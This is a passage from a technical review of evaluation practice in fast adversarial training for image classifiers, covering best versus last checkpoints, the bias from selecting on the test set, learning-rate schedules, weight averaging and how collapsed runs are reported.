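They then selected the best checkpoint for plain PGD training too. With the same architecture and 20-step test attack as the TRADES paper, it reached 57.7% accuracy, 1.1 points above the published TRADES result. Under their own, slightly stronger attack, PGD training reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. Their introduction compares an error of 43.2% for PGD training with 43.4% for TRADES, but these figures come from different attacks, so the comparisons above, which each use a single attack, are better evidence.

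The results under the stronger attack are enough to show how a mismatch in checkpoints creates a gain:

| Comparison | TRADES | PGD training | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against best | 55.0% | 56.8% | −1.8 |
| Last against last | 49.4% | 48.6% | +0.8 |
| TRADES best against PGD last | 55.0% | 48.6% | +6.4 |
| TRADES last against PGD best | 49.4% | 56.8% | −7.4 |

In general, when a paper compares the best checkpoint of method A with the last checkpoint of method B,

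reported lead = (best of A − best of B) + (best of B − last of B)

The second bracket does not depend on method A. For PGD training it is 8.2 points, which is enough to turn a 1.8-point deficit into a 6.4-point lead.

The re-examination with early stopping shows only that the published evidence for a large gain from TRADES over PGD training was unsound, not that the two methods are equally good. Its tests used PGD attacks, and when You and Lee used AutoAttack on a smaller network, they found TRADES 1.83 points ahead.

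A similar mismatch may have helped FGSM-RS in its original comparison with PGD training. The published PGD run lasted 205 epochs, long enough for severe robust overfitting, while the FGSM-RS run lasted only 30.

### What fast-training papers report

Many papers on fast adversarial training now report both the best and the last checkpoint for each method. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced FGSM-SDI in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* and reported both the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy and the last one. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* for ETA, which adjusts the loss according to whether the network classifies the clean image correctly. They argue that the best checkpoint shows what a method can achieve and the last one shows how stable it is.

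Both papers choose the best checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-10 and then test it with other attacks, so it may not be the best checkpoint under AutoAttack. In Jia and colleagues' results, PGD training reached 48.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 48.93% at its last.

The Tiny-ImageNet results of Gui and colleagues show how much the second row can add. In the table, FGSM-MEP starts its attack from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs, TDAT is the predecessor to ETA from Gui's group, and MART is a multi-step method.

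| AutoAttack accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet | Best | Last | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 17.20% | 16.69% | 0.51 |
| FGSM-MEP | 17.00% | 14.86% | 2.14 |
| TDAT | 16.17% | 16.05% | 0.12 |
| MART | 15.53% | 9.26% | 6.27 |
| FGSM-SDI | 15.43% | 12.47% | 2.96 |
| FGSM-RS | 13.09% | 13.09% | 0.00 |

The choice of checkpoint clearly matters for MART, which falls from fourth place to last. It also reverses two other comparisons. FGSM-MEP beats TDAT by 0.83 points at the best checkpoint but loses to it by 1.19 at the last, and FGSM-SDI leads FGSM-RS by 2.34 points or trails it by 0.62, depending on the checkpoint. These are single figures with no spread across seeds, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

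The size of ETA's lead also depends on which checkpoints are compared. Gui and colleagues report a gain of 1.03 points under AutoAttack, measured against TDAT's best checkpoint. ETA's lead over FGSM-MEP is only 0.20 points between their best checkpoints, but 1.83 points between their last. Comparing ETA's best checkpoint with FGSM-MEP's last would give a lead of 2.34 points.

Other papers use either the last or the best checkpoint, depending on the purpose. For example, in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) tested the final network to check whether a run had collapsed. Otherwise they used the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test images.

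The convention has not settled since. Two papers from 2026 follow different rules:

- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial*, print the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, the final one, and the number of runs out of three that stayed stable.
- Pan and Yao test only the validation-selected checkpoint. Their ranking therefore compares networks that a user could have picked, but it does not show how much robustness each method lost afterwards.

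Zhao and colleagues report a case where the best-checkpoint results alone would mislead. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign's best checkpoint scored 17.02% under AutoAttack, ahead of the 15.72% for FGSM-RS with the paper's new penalty on outlying weights. By the end of training, GradAlign had fallen to 0.00%, while the penalised method was at 15.70%.

Whichever checkpoint a paper uses, clean and robust accuracy must come from the same one. In the runs of Jia and colleagues, FGSM-RS had 73.81% clean and 37.07% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, and 83.82% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy at its last. A table that combined the higher clean accuracy with the higher robust accuracy would show 83.82% and 37.07%, a result that neither checkpoint achieved.

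### How the learning-rate schedule changes the gap

Jia and colleagues trained the same methods with two learning-rate schedules. The step schedule lasted 110 epochs and cut the rate at epochs 100 and 105. The cyclic schedule was shorter and raised the rate before lowering it to zero. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Method | Step schedule, best | Step schedule, last | Cyclic schedule, best and last |
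|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.68% | 48.93% | 46.83% |
| FGSM-SDI | 48.50% | 47.91% | 46.21% |
| GradAlign | 43.45% | 42.63% | 44.06% |
| Free-AT | 42.17% | 41.17% | 40.30% |
| FGSM-RS | 37.07% | 0.00% | 42.92% |

With the cyclic schedule, the best and last scores were identical for every method. As the learning rate approaches zero, the weights barely change, so choosing between neighbouring checkpoints makes little difference. The run is also short enough to end before robust overfitting sets in. PGD training took 71 minutes with this schedule and 265 minutes with the other.

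Keeping training short matters at least as much as decaying the learning rate to zero. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with a cyclic and a cosine schedule, both of which lower the rate to zero, and robust overfitting appeared with both. With FGSM-RS, a 50-epoch cyclic run ended at 46.78% robust accuracy, slightly above the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch run and 6.6 points above its last. They warn that the number of epochs must be chosen carefully, because too short a run leaves the network undertrained and too long a run makes it overfit.

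The step schedule in the table also limits the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last, since training stops ten epochs after the first learning-rate cut. Rice and colleagues trained for a hundred epochs after theirs. This probably explains why robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell by only 0.37 points with PGD training in the runs of Jia and colleagues, but by 8.2 points in the longer runs. The public TRADES code stops just one epoch after its first cut, at 76 epochs. When Rice and colleagues extended that schedule to 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the first cut was the best of the run. A paper can therefore report the last checkpoint and still benefit from early stopping, if someone chose the length of the run based on robust accuracy.

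Reporting the best checkpoint doesn't remove the effect of the learning-rate schedule, which can also lower the best score. With the step schedule, FGSM-RS collapsed at about epoch 70, long before the first cut in the learning rate. Its best checkpoint therefore came from the phase with a high learning rate and lacked the jump in robust accuracy that usually follows a cut. It reached 37.07%, almost six points below the cyclic run.

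Readers need to know the training schedule to interpret either the best or the last checkpoint's accuracy. For FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at 8/255, Gui and colleagues report three different pairs of PGD-10 accuracies in three tables: 43.25% at the best checkpoint and 1.23% at the last, 47.66% at both, and 44.46% at the best and 43.77% at the last. The identical scores resemble the cyclic result of Jia and colleagues, so the training schedules may have differed. Each pair would lead to a different conclusion about how stable FGSM-RS is.

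The problem also affects comparisons between studies. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, the AutoAttack scores for PGD training, GradAlign and Free-AT match the last-checkpoint scores in the table above to two decimal places, so that comparison appears to rank last checkpoints. The FastAT Benchmark ranks checkpoints selected on validation data. Using the best checkpoints would raise Free-AT's score by one point and lower PGD training's by a quarter of a point.

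### What weight averaging can and cannot do

Weight averaging should narrow the gap, much as a low learning rate does. Each average includes mostly the same past weights as the one before, so accuracy fluctuates less from epoch to epoch and a lucky epoch stands out less. But if robust accuracy declines over a hundred epochs, the averaged network's accuracy will decline too, a few epochs later.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested this limit in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with TRADES, weight averaging and a cosine-annealed learning rate. The model performed best on held-out images at epoch 86. AutoAttack accuracy was 54.57% at that epoch and 44.89% at the end, a loss of 9.68 points despite the averaging. With their decay rate of 0.995, the average covers about the last 200 batches, or eight epochs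 at their batch size, while the decline had more than 300 epochs to develop.

More training data did close the gap between the best and last checkpoints. When Wang and colleagues added 20 million images generated by a diffusion model, the same 400-epoch run scored 63.69% at the best epoch and 63.84% at the last. In a separate series of runs, the score fell from the best epoch to the last by 9.08 points with no generated images, 6.86 with 50,000 and 0.80 with 200,000.

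The FastAT Benchmark uses no generated images, but the gap between its best and last checkpoints is probably still much smaller than 8 points, mostly because its training schedule is short. Confirming this would require the last-checkpoint scores for each method.

### The case for each checkpoint

The main argument for the last checkpoint is that it shows whether a method is stable. A user who trains a stable method can simply let training finish. Gui and colleagues make this argument for ETA, whose best and last PGD-10 accuracies stayed close to each other in runs of 30 to 300 epochs.

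Skipping the search for a best checkpoint also saves computation, which matters more for one-step training than for PGD training. A PGD-10 attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes as many passes as an epoch of FGSM training. Running this attack after every epoch doubles the computation a fast method needs, and a published training time that excludes this testing is too low.

However, the last epoch can be a poor sample. Rice and colleagues trained one network with extra unlabelled images, and its robust accuracy varied by almost ten points across epochs even after training had converged. The final five epochs averaged 52.9%, and the best epoch reached 59.8%. The last checkpoint alone could have scored almost anywhere between those figures. Averaging the scores of the last five epochs, as they did, gives a steadier figure.

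The argument for early stopping is that a sensible user would do it. If a network loses eight points of robustness in the second half of training, the user can deploy a better checkpoint saved earlier. The experimenter also chooses the length of the run, so reporting the last checkpoint penalises a method if the schedule is too long for it. Users have no test labels for choosing a checkpoint, but Rice and colleagues found that held-out training images work almost as well.

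The right checkpoint also depends on what the paper claims. A method can raise peak robustness, slow the decline after it, or both. In tests by Rice and colleagues, adding Cutout augmentation to PGD training reduced the drop after the peak to 2.1 points, but the best checkpoint reached 53.3%, the same as with plain PGD training. Comparing last checkpoints would correctly show that Cutout slows robust overfitting, but not that it makes the best available network more robust.

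### One selection procedure for every method

Every method in a comparison, including the PGD reference, should use the same checkpoint selection procedure. The experimenter should fix this procedure before seeing any results and state which images and attack it uses and how often it runs. The experimenter can copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper only if that paper used the same procedure and the schedules match.

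For each method, the results table should show clean accuracy and accuracy under the final attack at both the selected and the last checkpoint, along with the selected epoch. If a new method leads at only one of these checkpoints, the paper should limit its claim to that checkpoint.

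## How much does choosing a checkpoint on the test set inflate its score?

An experimenter who reports the checkpoint with the best test score uses the same images to choose the network and to score it. Part of that score is luck, because among equally robust checkpoints, the one that happens to suit those images wins. On CIFAR-10, this luck probably adds about a quarter of a point. That is small compared with the effect of the training recipe or the attack, but about as large as the gap between the strongest one-step methods in the FastAT Benchmark.

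### The highest of several noisy scores

Let a be the robust accuracy that a checkpoint would have, under a given attack, on an unlimited supply of images like those in the test set. A test on n images misses this true value by a random error with standard deviation

σ = √(a(1 − a)/n)

The standard error σ of the measured accuracy is 0.5 points for 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 50%. The error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so the score of a single checkpoint is right on average.

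Now suppose that a run saves T checkpoints with the same true accuracy a, and that their errors are independent. The checkpoint with the highest score usually has a positive error. On average, its score exceeds a by

bias = σ · m_T

where m_T is the expected maximum of T independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For T = 10, m_T is 1.54, so the bias is about 0.8 points.

In practice the errors are far from independent. All checkpoints face the same test images, and an attack that succeeds on an image for one checkpoint usually succeeds for the others. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints, each error has a part that all checkpoints share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score by the same amount and cannot change which one is highest. Only the separate part, with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ), contributes to the bias:

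bias = σ · √(1 − ρ) · m_T

With ρ = 0.9, the bias for ten checkpoints falls to 0.24 points. The table gives the bias in points for other cases, again with 10,000 images and 50% accuracy.

| Equally good checkpoints | m_T | Independent errors | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
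| 200 | 2.75 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The correlation follows from how often two checkpoints disagree. If both have accuracy a, and d is the share of test images that exactly one of them classifies correctly, then

ρ = 1 − d / (2a(1 − a))

At 50% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 means the two checkpoints disagree on a fraction d = 5% of the images. Anyone who stores the result for each image can measure d and estimate the bias from it.

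Pan provides a rough check on the value of 0.9. It recorded which of 500 held-out images each of sixteen healthy networks still classified correctly under AutoAttack, then compared the networks in pairs using Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement. The mean τ was 0.82. If each image is scored only as right or wrong, the usual version of τ equals the correlation. These networks came from different training runs and methods, so checkpoints from a single run should agree more closely.

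The formula also assumes that all the checkpoints are equally good, which gives luck the most room. With two checkpoints whose true accuracies differ by Δ, the average bias in the winner's score is

bias = s · φ(Δ/s), with s = √(d/n)

where φ is the standard normal density. If they disagree on 5% of 10,000 images, s is 0.22 points. The bias is then 0.09 points when Δ is zero but less than 0.01 when Δ is half a point, because the better checkpoint almost always wins.

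### The hold-out run

In one PGD training run on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues held 1,000 images out of the training set and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. That checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set itself, a difference of 20 images in 10,000. They concluded that choosing on the test set does not appear to cause significant overfitting to it.

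The run shows that 1,000 images are enough to avoid the large losses of robust overfitting, but it is weaker evidence about the bias. The 0.2-point gap could come from luck on the test images. The test-selected network may also really have been slightly better, because 10,000 images identify a good checkpoint more reliably than 1,000 do. The gap could not have been negative, since no checkpoint can beat the one chosen for having the highest score on those same test images. If the two checkpoints disagreed on 5% of the test images, the difference between their scores had a standard error of 0.22 points. Repeating the run with other seeds could easily give a gap of zero or 0.5 points.

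Two studies from other fields directly measure how much of a chosen checkpoint's gain is luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied language models. They split the test questions into halves, chose a checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. They measured luck as the difference between the two gains, averaged over 200 random splits of each run's questions. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) swaps two pools of data in the same way and also varies the number of candidate checkpoints from 1 to 80.

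Researchers could do the same for fast adversarial training without retraining if they have stored the result for each test image at each epoch. Each half of the test set would contain 5,000 images, so the measured inflation from chance would be about 1.4 times as large as on the full set.

### Real peaks and lucky ones

The best checkpoint on a jagged learning curve may really be more robust than the others, not just lucky on the test set. In the run that Rice and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images, robust accuracy at the best epoch was 6.9 points above the average of the last five epochs, which had a standard deviation of 4.32 points. Sampling error on 10,000 images is only 0.5 points. Even if it were independent from epoch to epoch, it would account for about 1.3% of the variance (0.5² divided by 4.32²), so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the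 networks.

The same ratio gives an estimate of how much luck raised the best score. If the true accuracies and the errors both follow normal distributions, luck accounts for about 1.3% of the best checkpoint's 6.9-point advantage over the average, or 0.09 points. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from only five epochs. Still, a user with held-out images could have found a checkpoint close to this peak, so the peak score describes a network that the method can produce.

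For plain PGD training, sampling error alone could explain the 0.41-point standard deviation over the last five epochs of the CIFAR-10 run, so a checkpoint that scores half a point above its neighbours may be no better than they are.

### When the bias favours one method

Luck distorts a comparison only if one method gets more of it:

reported lead = true lead + (bias of method A − bias of method B)

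Most of the bias cancels if both methods choose among the same number of checkpoints on the test set and their curves have a similar shape. If only one method uses the test set to choose, ten equally good checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 would give it an extra 0.24 points.

The number of saved checkpoints has only a small effect on the inflation. At the same correlation, a method with 200 checkpoints gains 0.11 points more than one with 30. The real difference is probably smaller, because many of the 200 would come from epochs with a low learning rate and be almost identical.

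The bias is larger when a model changes more from epoch to epoch. If consecutive checkpoints of one method disagree on 20% of the images instead of 5%, its bias with ten candidates rises from 0.24 to 0.49 points. Weight averaging reduces the bias because it smooths these changes. Comparing an averaged method with an unaveraged one on their best test checkpoints therefore gives the unaveraged one a small advantage.

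*Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows how a ranking can be distorted when only one program selects its model on the test data. Their program Orcetra, which searches for a good model for a table of data, scored several dozen candidates per dataset on the test data and reported the highest score, while its two competitors used the test data once. The measured bias was at most 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of σ√(2 ln T), a simple upper limit on the expected bias. Zhang and Zhao attribute the smaller bias to scoring all candidates on the same test data, which cancels most of the noise. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same effect for image classifiers, in theory and in experiments.

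After Zhang and Zhao corrected the protocol, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the drop, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest. A bias of a quarter of a point was therefore enough to decide the result on about one dataset in twenty.

Choosing a checkpoint on the test set does not explain larger leads. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli chose checkpoints this way, but their unclipped version of FGSM-RS reached 47.56% under PGD-50-10, compared with 43.57% for the original, and luck cannot plausibly explain a four-point lead. Using one attack to select the checkpoint and another to report its score does not remove the bias, because both attacks use the same images. In Pan's networks, the images still classified correctly under a 20-step PGD attack were almost exactly those still classified correctly under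 AutoAttack, with a τ of 0.984.

### Hyperparameters and seeds chosen on the test set

The formula applies to anything an experimenter chooses by test score. Someone who tries five values of a loss weight and keeps the best of 30 checkpoints from each run has chosen from 150 networks. Predictions also differ more between networks from separate runs than between checkpoints from one run, so trying another setting inflates the best score more than adding another checkpoint does.

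Rice and colleagues compared thirteen learning-rate schedules for PGD training by their lowest test error. The default schedule reached 46.7%, and the best one, with a lower rate after the first cut, reached 46.0%. If all thirteen were equally good and the networks correlated at 0.82, as Pan's did, luck on the test images would give the winner an advantage of about 0.35 points, half of the 0.7-point gain, and luck in the training runs would add to that. But the schedules clearly differed in quality, since the worst had an error of 51.0%. The schedule with the next-lowest rate reached 46.1%, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real.

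The same paper compares two methods whose checkpoints were chosen differently. The plain network, stopped early using held-out images, had 46.9% error. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, had 46.3%, but that is for its best test checkpoint at the best of several blending strengths. Choosing the plain network's checkpoint on the test set too lowers its error to 46.7%, which removes a third of the gap.

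Choosing a seed by test score is the clearest case of rewarding luck. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) found that searching many seeds easily turns up networks that score much better than average. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) tested whether such seeds are really better by dividing the CIFAR-10 test set into two parts and training many networks that differed only in their seed. The top quarter of runs on the first part were only 0.02% better than average on the second. With 64 epochs of training, the best run on the first part was no better than average on the second.

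Those experiments used ordinary training. In one-step adversarial training, the seed can determine whether a run collapses, and the difference between a collapsed run and a stable one is large enough to carry over to new images. This is still a poor reason to choose a particular seed, because the same seed may not produce the same random choices in another user's code.

### Which data chose Pan's loss weights?

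Besides resetting the weights, Pan's method adds two terms to the loss. One penalises differences between the network's outputs on each clean image and its altered version, and the other penalises the pattern of these differences across a batch. Pan reports choosing the strength of each term through small sweeps, and gives the AutoAttack scores from the CIFAR-100 sweep in a table. The final setting averages 27.15%, 0.51 points above LIET and 0.25 above PGD training with weight averaging.

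The checkpoints in these runs were chosen using held-out images, but it is less clear which images were used to choose the loss weights. For Tiny-ImageNet, Pan justifies keeping the original weights by citing the AutoAttack score of an alternative, so AutoAttack results appear to have informed at least that decision. Pan ran the final AutoAttack tests on the full test set. If the trial scores in the sweep come from the same images, the CIFAR-100 result includes some selection bias.

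Selection on the test set probably inflates the score only modestly. The sweep covers eleven combinations of loss weights. If all were equally good, with one run each and a correlation of 0.82, luck would raise the best score by about 0.3 points. But the scores ranged from 11.20% to 27.15%, so only a few combinations were real contenders. Pan also averaged four seeds at the final setting, which cancels part of the luck. A neighbouring setting scored 27.12% on its one seed, so the peak does not depend on a single lucky combination. The lead over LIET therefore looks too large for selection alone to explain, but selection could explain the 0.25-point lead over PGD training.

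Elsewhere, Pan clearly did not just pick the highest test score. Pan triggered the reset after an eight-point drop in validation robustness, even though a five-point threshold gave a higher average accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (50.59% versus 50.45%). Validation curves had suggested the eight-point threshold, since healthy runs never dropped by more than 6.5 points and collapsing runs dropped by at least 9.6.

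Another imbalance, which is harder to quantify, is that LIET got no new sweep in this comparison, because Pan took the competing methods' scores from the FastAT Benchmark instead of retraining the methods. Knowing which images guided Pan's sweep would settle the question of test-set bias, and repeating the sweep with held-out scores would show whether it leads to the same weights.

### Evidence that the bias is usually small

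Thousands of papers have chosen models on the same CIFAR-10 test images, so the accumulated bias could be much larger than that from one run. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2018) tested this by scoring 30 existing classifiers on about 2,000 new images that closely matched the originals. The accuracy of well-known networks fell from 93% to about 85%, but the old scores predicted the new ones well.

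*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to 1.7 points on a new one, and that the figure for ImageNet was 1.1. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the gains should have been smaller on new images. All models were less accurate on the new test sets, but their ranking changed little.

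This is good evidence that large improvements on CIFAR-10 are real, but weaker evidence about a lead of 0.2 points. At 85% accuracy, a score on 2,000 images has a standard error of 0.8 points, and the classifiers in the study often differed by several points. The study also measured clean accuracy, which usually peaks near the end of training. Robust accuracy often peaks much earlier, so the choice of checkpoint affects it more.

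The bias can be much larger when the test data contain few informative examples. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited software that detects intrusions from records of computer activity. They trained 40 networks in each of four configurations and saved seven checkpoints per network. Choosing the checkpoint by its test score, instead of keeping the last one, raised the detection score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their test sets has only 46 attack targets among 357,173 items, so a few items can change the score considerably.

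Some of that increase may reflect real differences between checkpoints. But most of it disappeared when Moon and colleagues chose each network's epoch by the average scores of the other 39 networks, so the gain came mainly from matching a checkpoint to an individual network. The detectors ranked in the same order on both datasets, even though the scores were far too high. Choosing a checkpoint on the test set can inflate scores much less on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images in ten equal classes.

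### Choosing on held-out images

An experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint using images outside the test set. Pan and Yao use 1,000 of the 50,000 training images for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 training images for Tiny-ImageNet. The chosen network's test score is then right on average, because the test images did not influence the choice.

A small validation set makes the choice less reliable, however. The 1.6-point standard error of a score on 1,000 images includes errors that the checkpoints share, which do not affect the choice. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints' scores is more relevant, and it is 0.7 points if they disagree on 5% of the images. A checkpoint that is truly 0.7 points better would then score below the worse one about 16% of the time.

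The next table estimates how much a larger validation set improves the choice of checkpoint. It assumes ten checkpoints whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a correlation of 0.9. The gain is the average difference in true accuracy between the chosen checkpoint and a randomly picked one. The last column compares the compute needed to run PGD-10 after every epoch with the compute needed for an epoch of FGSM training.

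| Held-out images | Share of CIFAR-10 training set | Expected gain | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.24 points | 10% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 0.30 points | 20% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 0.37 points | 50% |

Under the same assumptions, choosing on the 10,000 test images would give a real gain of 0.41 points, and luck would add another 0.11 points to the reported score. That score would be about 0.28 points higher than with 1,000 held-out images, close to the 0.2 points in the run by Rice and colleagues. More than half of the 0.28 points would be real, so holding out images removes the bias but also slightly lowers actual robustness.

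Holding out validation images also leaves fewer for training. Within a comparison, this favours no method because all of them lose the same images, but it slightly disadvantages a new method against published scores from networks trained on all 50,000. For a fast method, 1,000 or 2,000 validation images are a reasonable compromise, because going to 5,000 adds half as much computation as training itself for a gain of about 0.1 points.

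Chang and colleagues found that larger validation sets helped only slightly in language-model training too. Going from 32 to about 310 validation questions raised accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points. But with all the validation questions, the chosen checkpoint was only 0.01 points better than the last one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Choosing a checkpoint may make similarly little difference in adversarial training with a short schedule and averaged weights. It is clearly worthwhile with a long schedule, where robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by several points.

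Checkpoints should also be selected by the same metric that the final table reports. In the same study, the checkpoint chosen by validation loss was 0.70 points worse than the last one. This is a reason to select adversarially trained networks by robust accuracy under a multi-step attack, although Pan found one collapsed network that still scored high on that measure.

Researchers can use the same held-out images to choose loss weights and learning rates, as long as they don't use the test set until every choice is final. The selected checkpoint's score on the held-out images is also inflated, by about 0.8 points for ten equally good checkpoints and 1,000 images at a correlation of 0.9. This score should never replace a test score, and a paper that reports both should label each one.

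## How should a run that collapses be reported?

When one-step training collapses partway through a run, the checkpoints saved just before the collapse are still moderately robust. An experimenter who selects the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy will usually pick one of these, so the results table will show a middling score for a run that collapsed.

### How early stopping turns zero into 40%

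Wong and colleagues reported both kinds of score for two versions of FGSM training that collapse on CIFAR-10, one with a zero start and one with a step size of twice the budget. At the end of each epoch, they attacked one batch of training images with five-step PGD and stopped the run if accuracy dropped suddenly. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255, averaged over three seeds.

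| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM, zero start, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
| FGSM-RS, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |

With a zero start, early stopping raises robust accuracy by 38.86 points and lowers clean accuracy by 14.04 points. Clean accuracy is low because training was unfinished. Judging by the training times, these runs stopped after about 19 of 30 epochs, when the learning rate was still more than half its maximum. FGSM-RS completed the schedule without collapsing and reached much higher clean and robust accuracy than the early-stopped runs.

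A user could deploy the network that scored 38.86%, but the method produces the one that scored 0.00% if nobody intervenes. A reader who sees only the 38.86% would mistake plain FGSM for a weaker but dependable method.

An early-stopped score also depends on when the collapse happens. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained FGSM-RS with 25 seeds on a 100-epoch schedule that cut the learning rate at epochs 50 and 75. They stopped each run when it collapsed, and none got past epoch 70. Runs that collapsed before the first cut did poorly because they were undertrained. Those that collapsed later consistently outperformed FGSM-RS on its usual 30-epoch schedule.

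### Raw and averaged weights during a collapse

Weight averaging can hide a collapse even if nobody stops the run. Pan retrained models with plain FGSM, using the FastAT Benchmark's recipe, and saved the raw weights and their running average every 100 batches. The raw weights collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three seeds. Within 100 batches, their accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse.

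To find out why training does not reverse the change, Pan tested networks on the straight line between the averaged weights w̄ and the raw weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1

The test covered twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value. Pan concludes that the training loss does little to prevent this movement, so random noise in the updates can carry the weights out of the robust region. An experimenter who monitors only the training loss and clean accuracy would not detect the problem.

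Pan argues that the average survives because the drift has no consistent direction and averaging cancels it. This informal argument treats two cases as one. If the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, averaging cancels the fluctuations. If they wander further away with each batch, as in a random walk, a plain average over the whole walk still has about a third of the variance of the final position. In that case, a running average of recent weights would mostly follow the raw weights with a delay.

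Averaging the weights delays a collapse but does not reliably prevent one. In the benchmark's released logs, 11 CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The averaged weights also collapsed in 4 of them, 6 to 24 epochs after the raw weights, and never collapsed in the other 7. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could reconstruct, after 1 to 29 epochs.

### Why plain FGSM scores 37.28% in the benchmark

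Pan and Yao report 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for plain FGSM, although its raw weights lose almost all their robustness by about epoch 20. The score comes from averaged weights selected by validation, which in a collapsing run picks an average that is still robust.

The other scores in the same row fit this explanation. Accuracy under PGD-10 is 42.99%, close to what Pan measured for the averaged weights during a collapse. Clean accuracy is 69.17%, the lowest of any method on CIFAR-10 and close to the 71.14% that Wong and colleagues got with early stopping. The 37.28% is in effect an early-stopped score, even though the recipe has no stopping rule.

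Resetting the raw weights to the average does not help plain FGSM either. When Pan tried this, the run scored 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's figure. Without a limit on resets, it reset 68 times in 100 epochs because the average was losing robustness too. Pan attributes this to a drift that, in plain FGSM, does have a consistent direction and moves the average with it.

Pan and Yao judge stability by the standard deviation across seeds, which misses this failure. Plain FGSM has a standard deviation of 0.30 points, compared with 0.41 for N-FGSM and 0.62 for GradAlign, so it looks the steadiest. If all its runs collapse at about the same time and averaging restores their accuracy to the same degree, the final scores will be close together, and only a count of collapsed runs would show the problem.

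### When validation selects a collapsed network

Checkpoint selection can also make the opposite mistake and choose a collapsed network. Pan describes two cases on CIFAR-10.

In the first case, the selected checkpoint had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. A network trained with plain FGSM that has not collapsed scores about the same under PGD-10, so the validation score alone does not reveal the collapse. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack did reveal it, because it had fallen to 0.055. Pan suggests multiplying the validation score by this cosine, which gives 0.432 × 0.055 = 0.02 for the collapsed checkpoint, compared with 0.44 × 0.82 = 0.36 for plain FGSM just before its collapse.

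This correction would not have caught the second case, which was one of the two collapsed runs mentioned earlier. Its test accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack, while its clean accuracy had risen to 92.6%. But PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images stayed high, at 59.2%, and the cosine was a healthy 0.854 at the end of training. Pan attributes the mismatch to the network memorising the validation distribution, and adds that no measurement on validation images could detect such a failure.

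The evidence for memorisation is weak. The network never trained on the validation images, which influenced only the choice of checkpoint. Even if a run saved 100 equally good checkpoints with independent errors, choosing the best would raise the validation score by only about four points, far less than the 34-point gap here.

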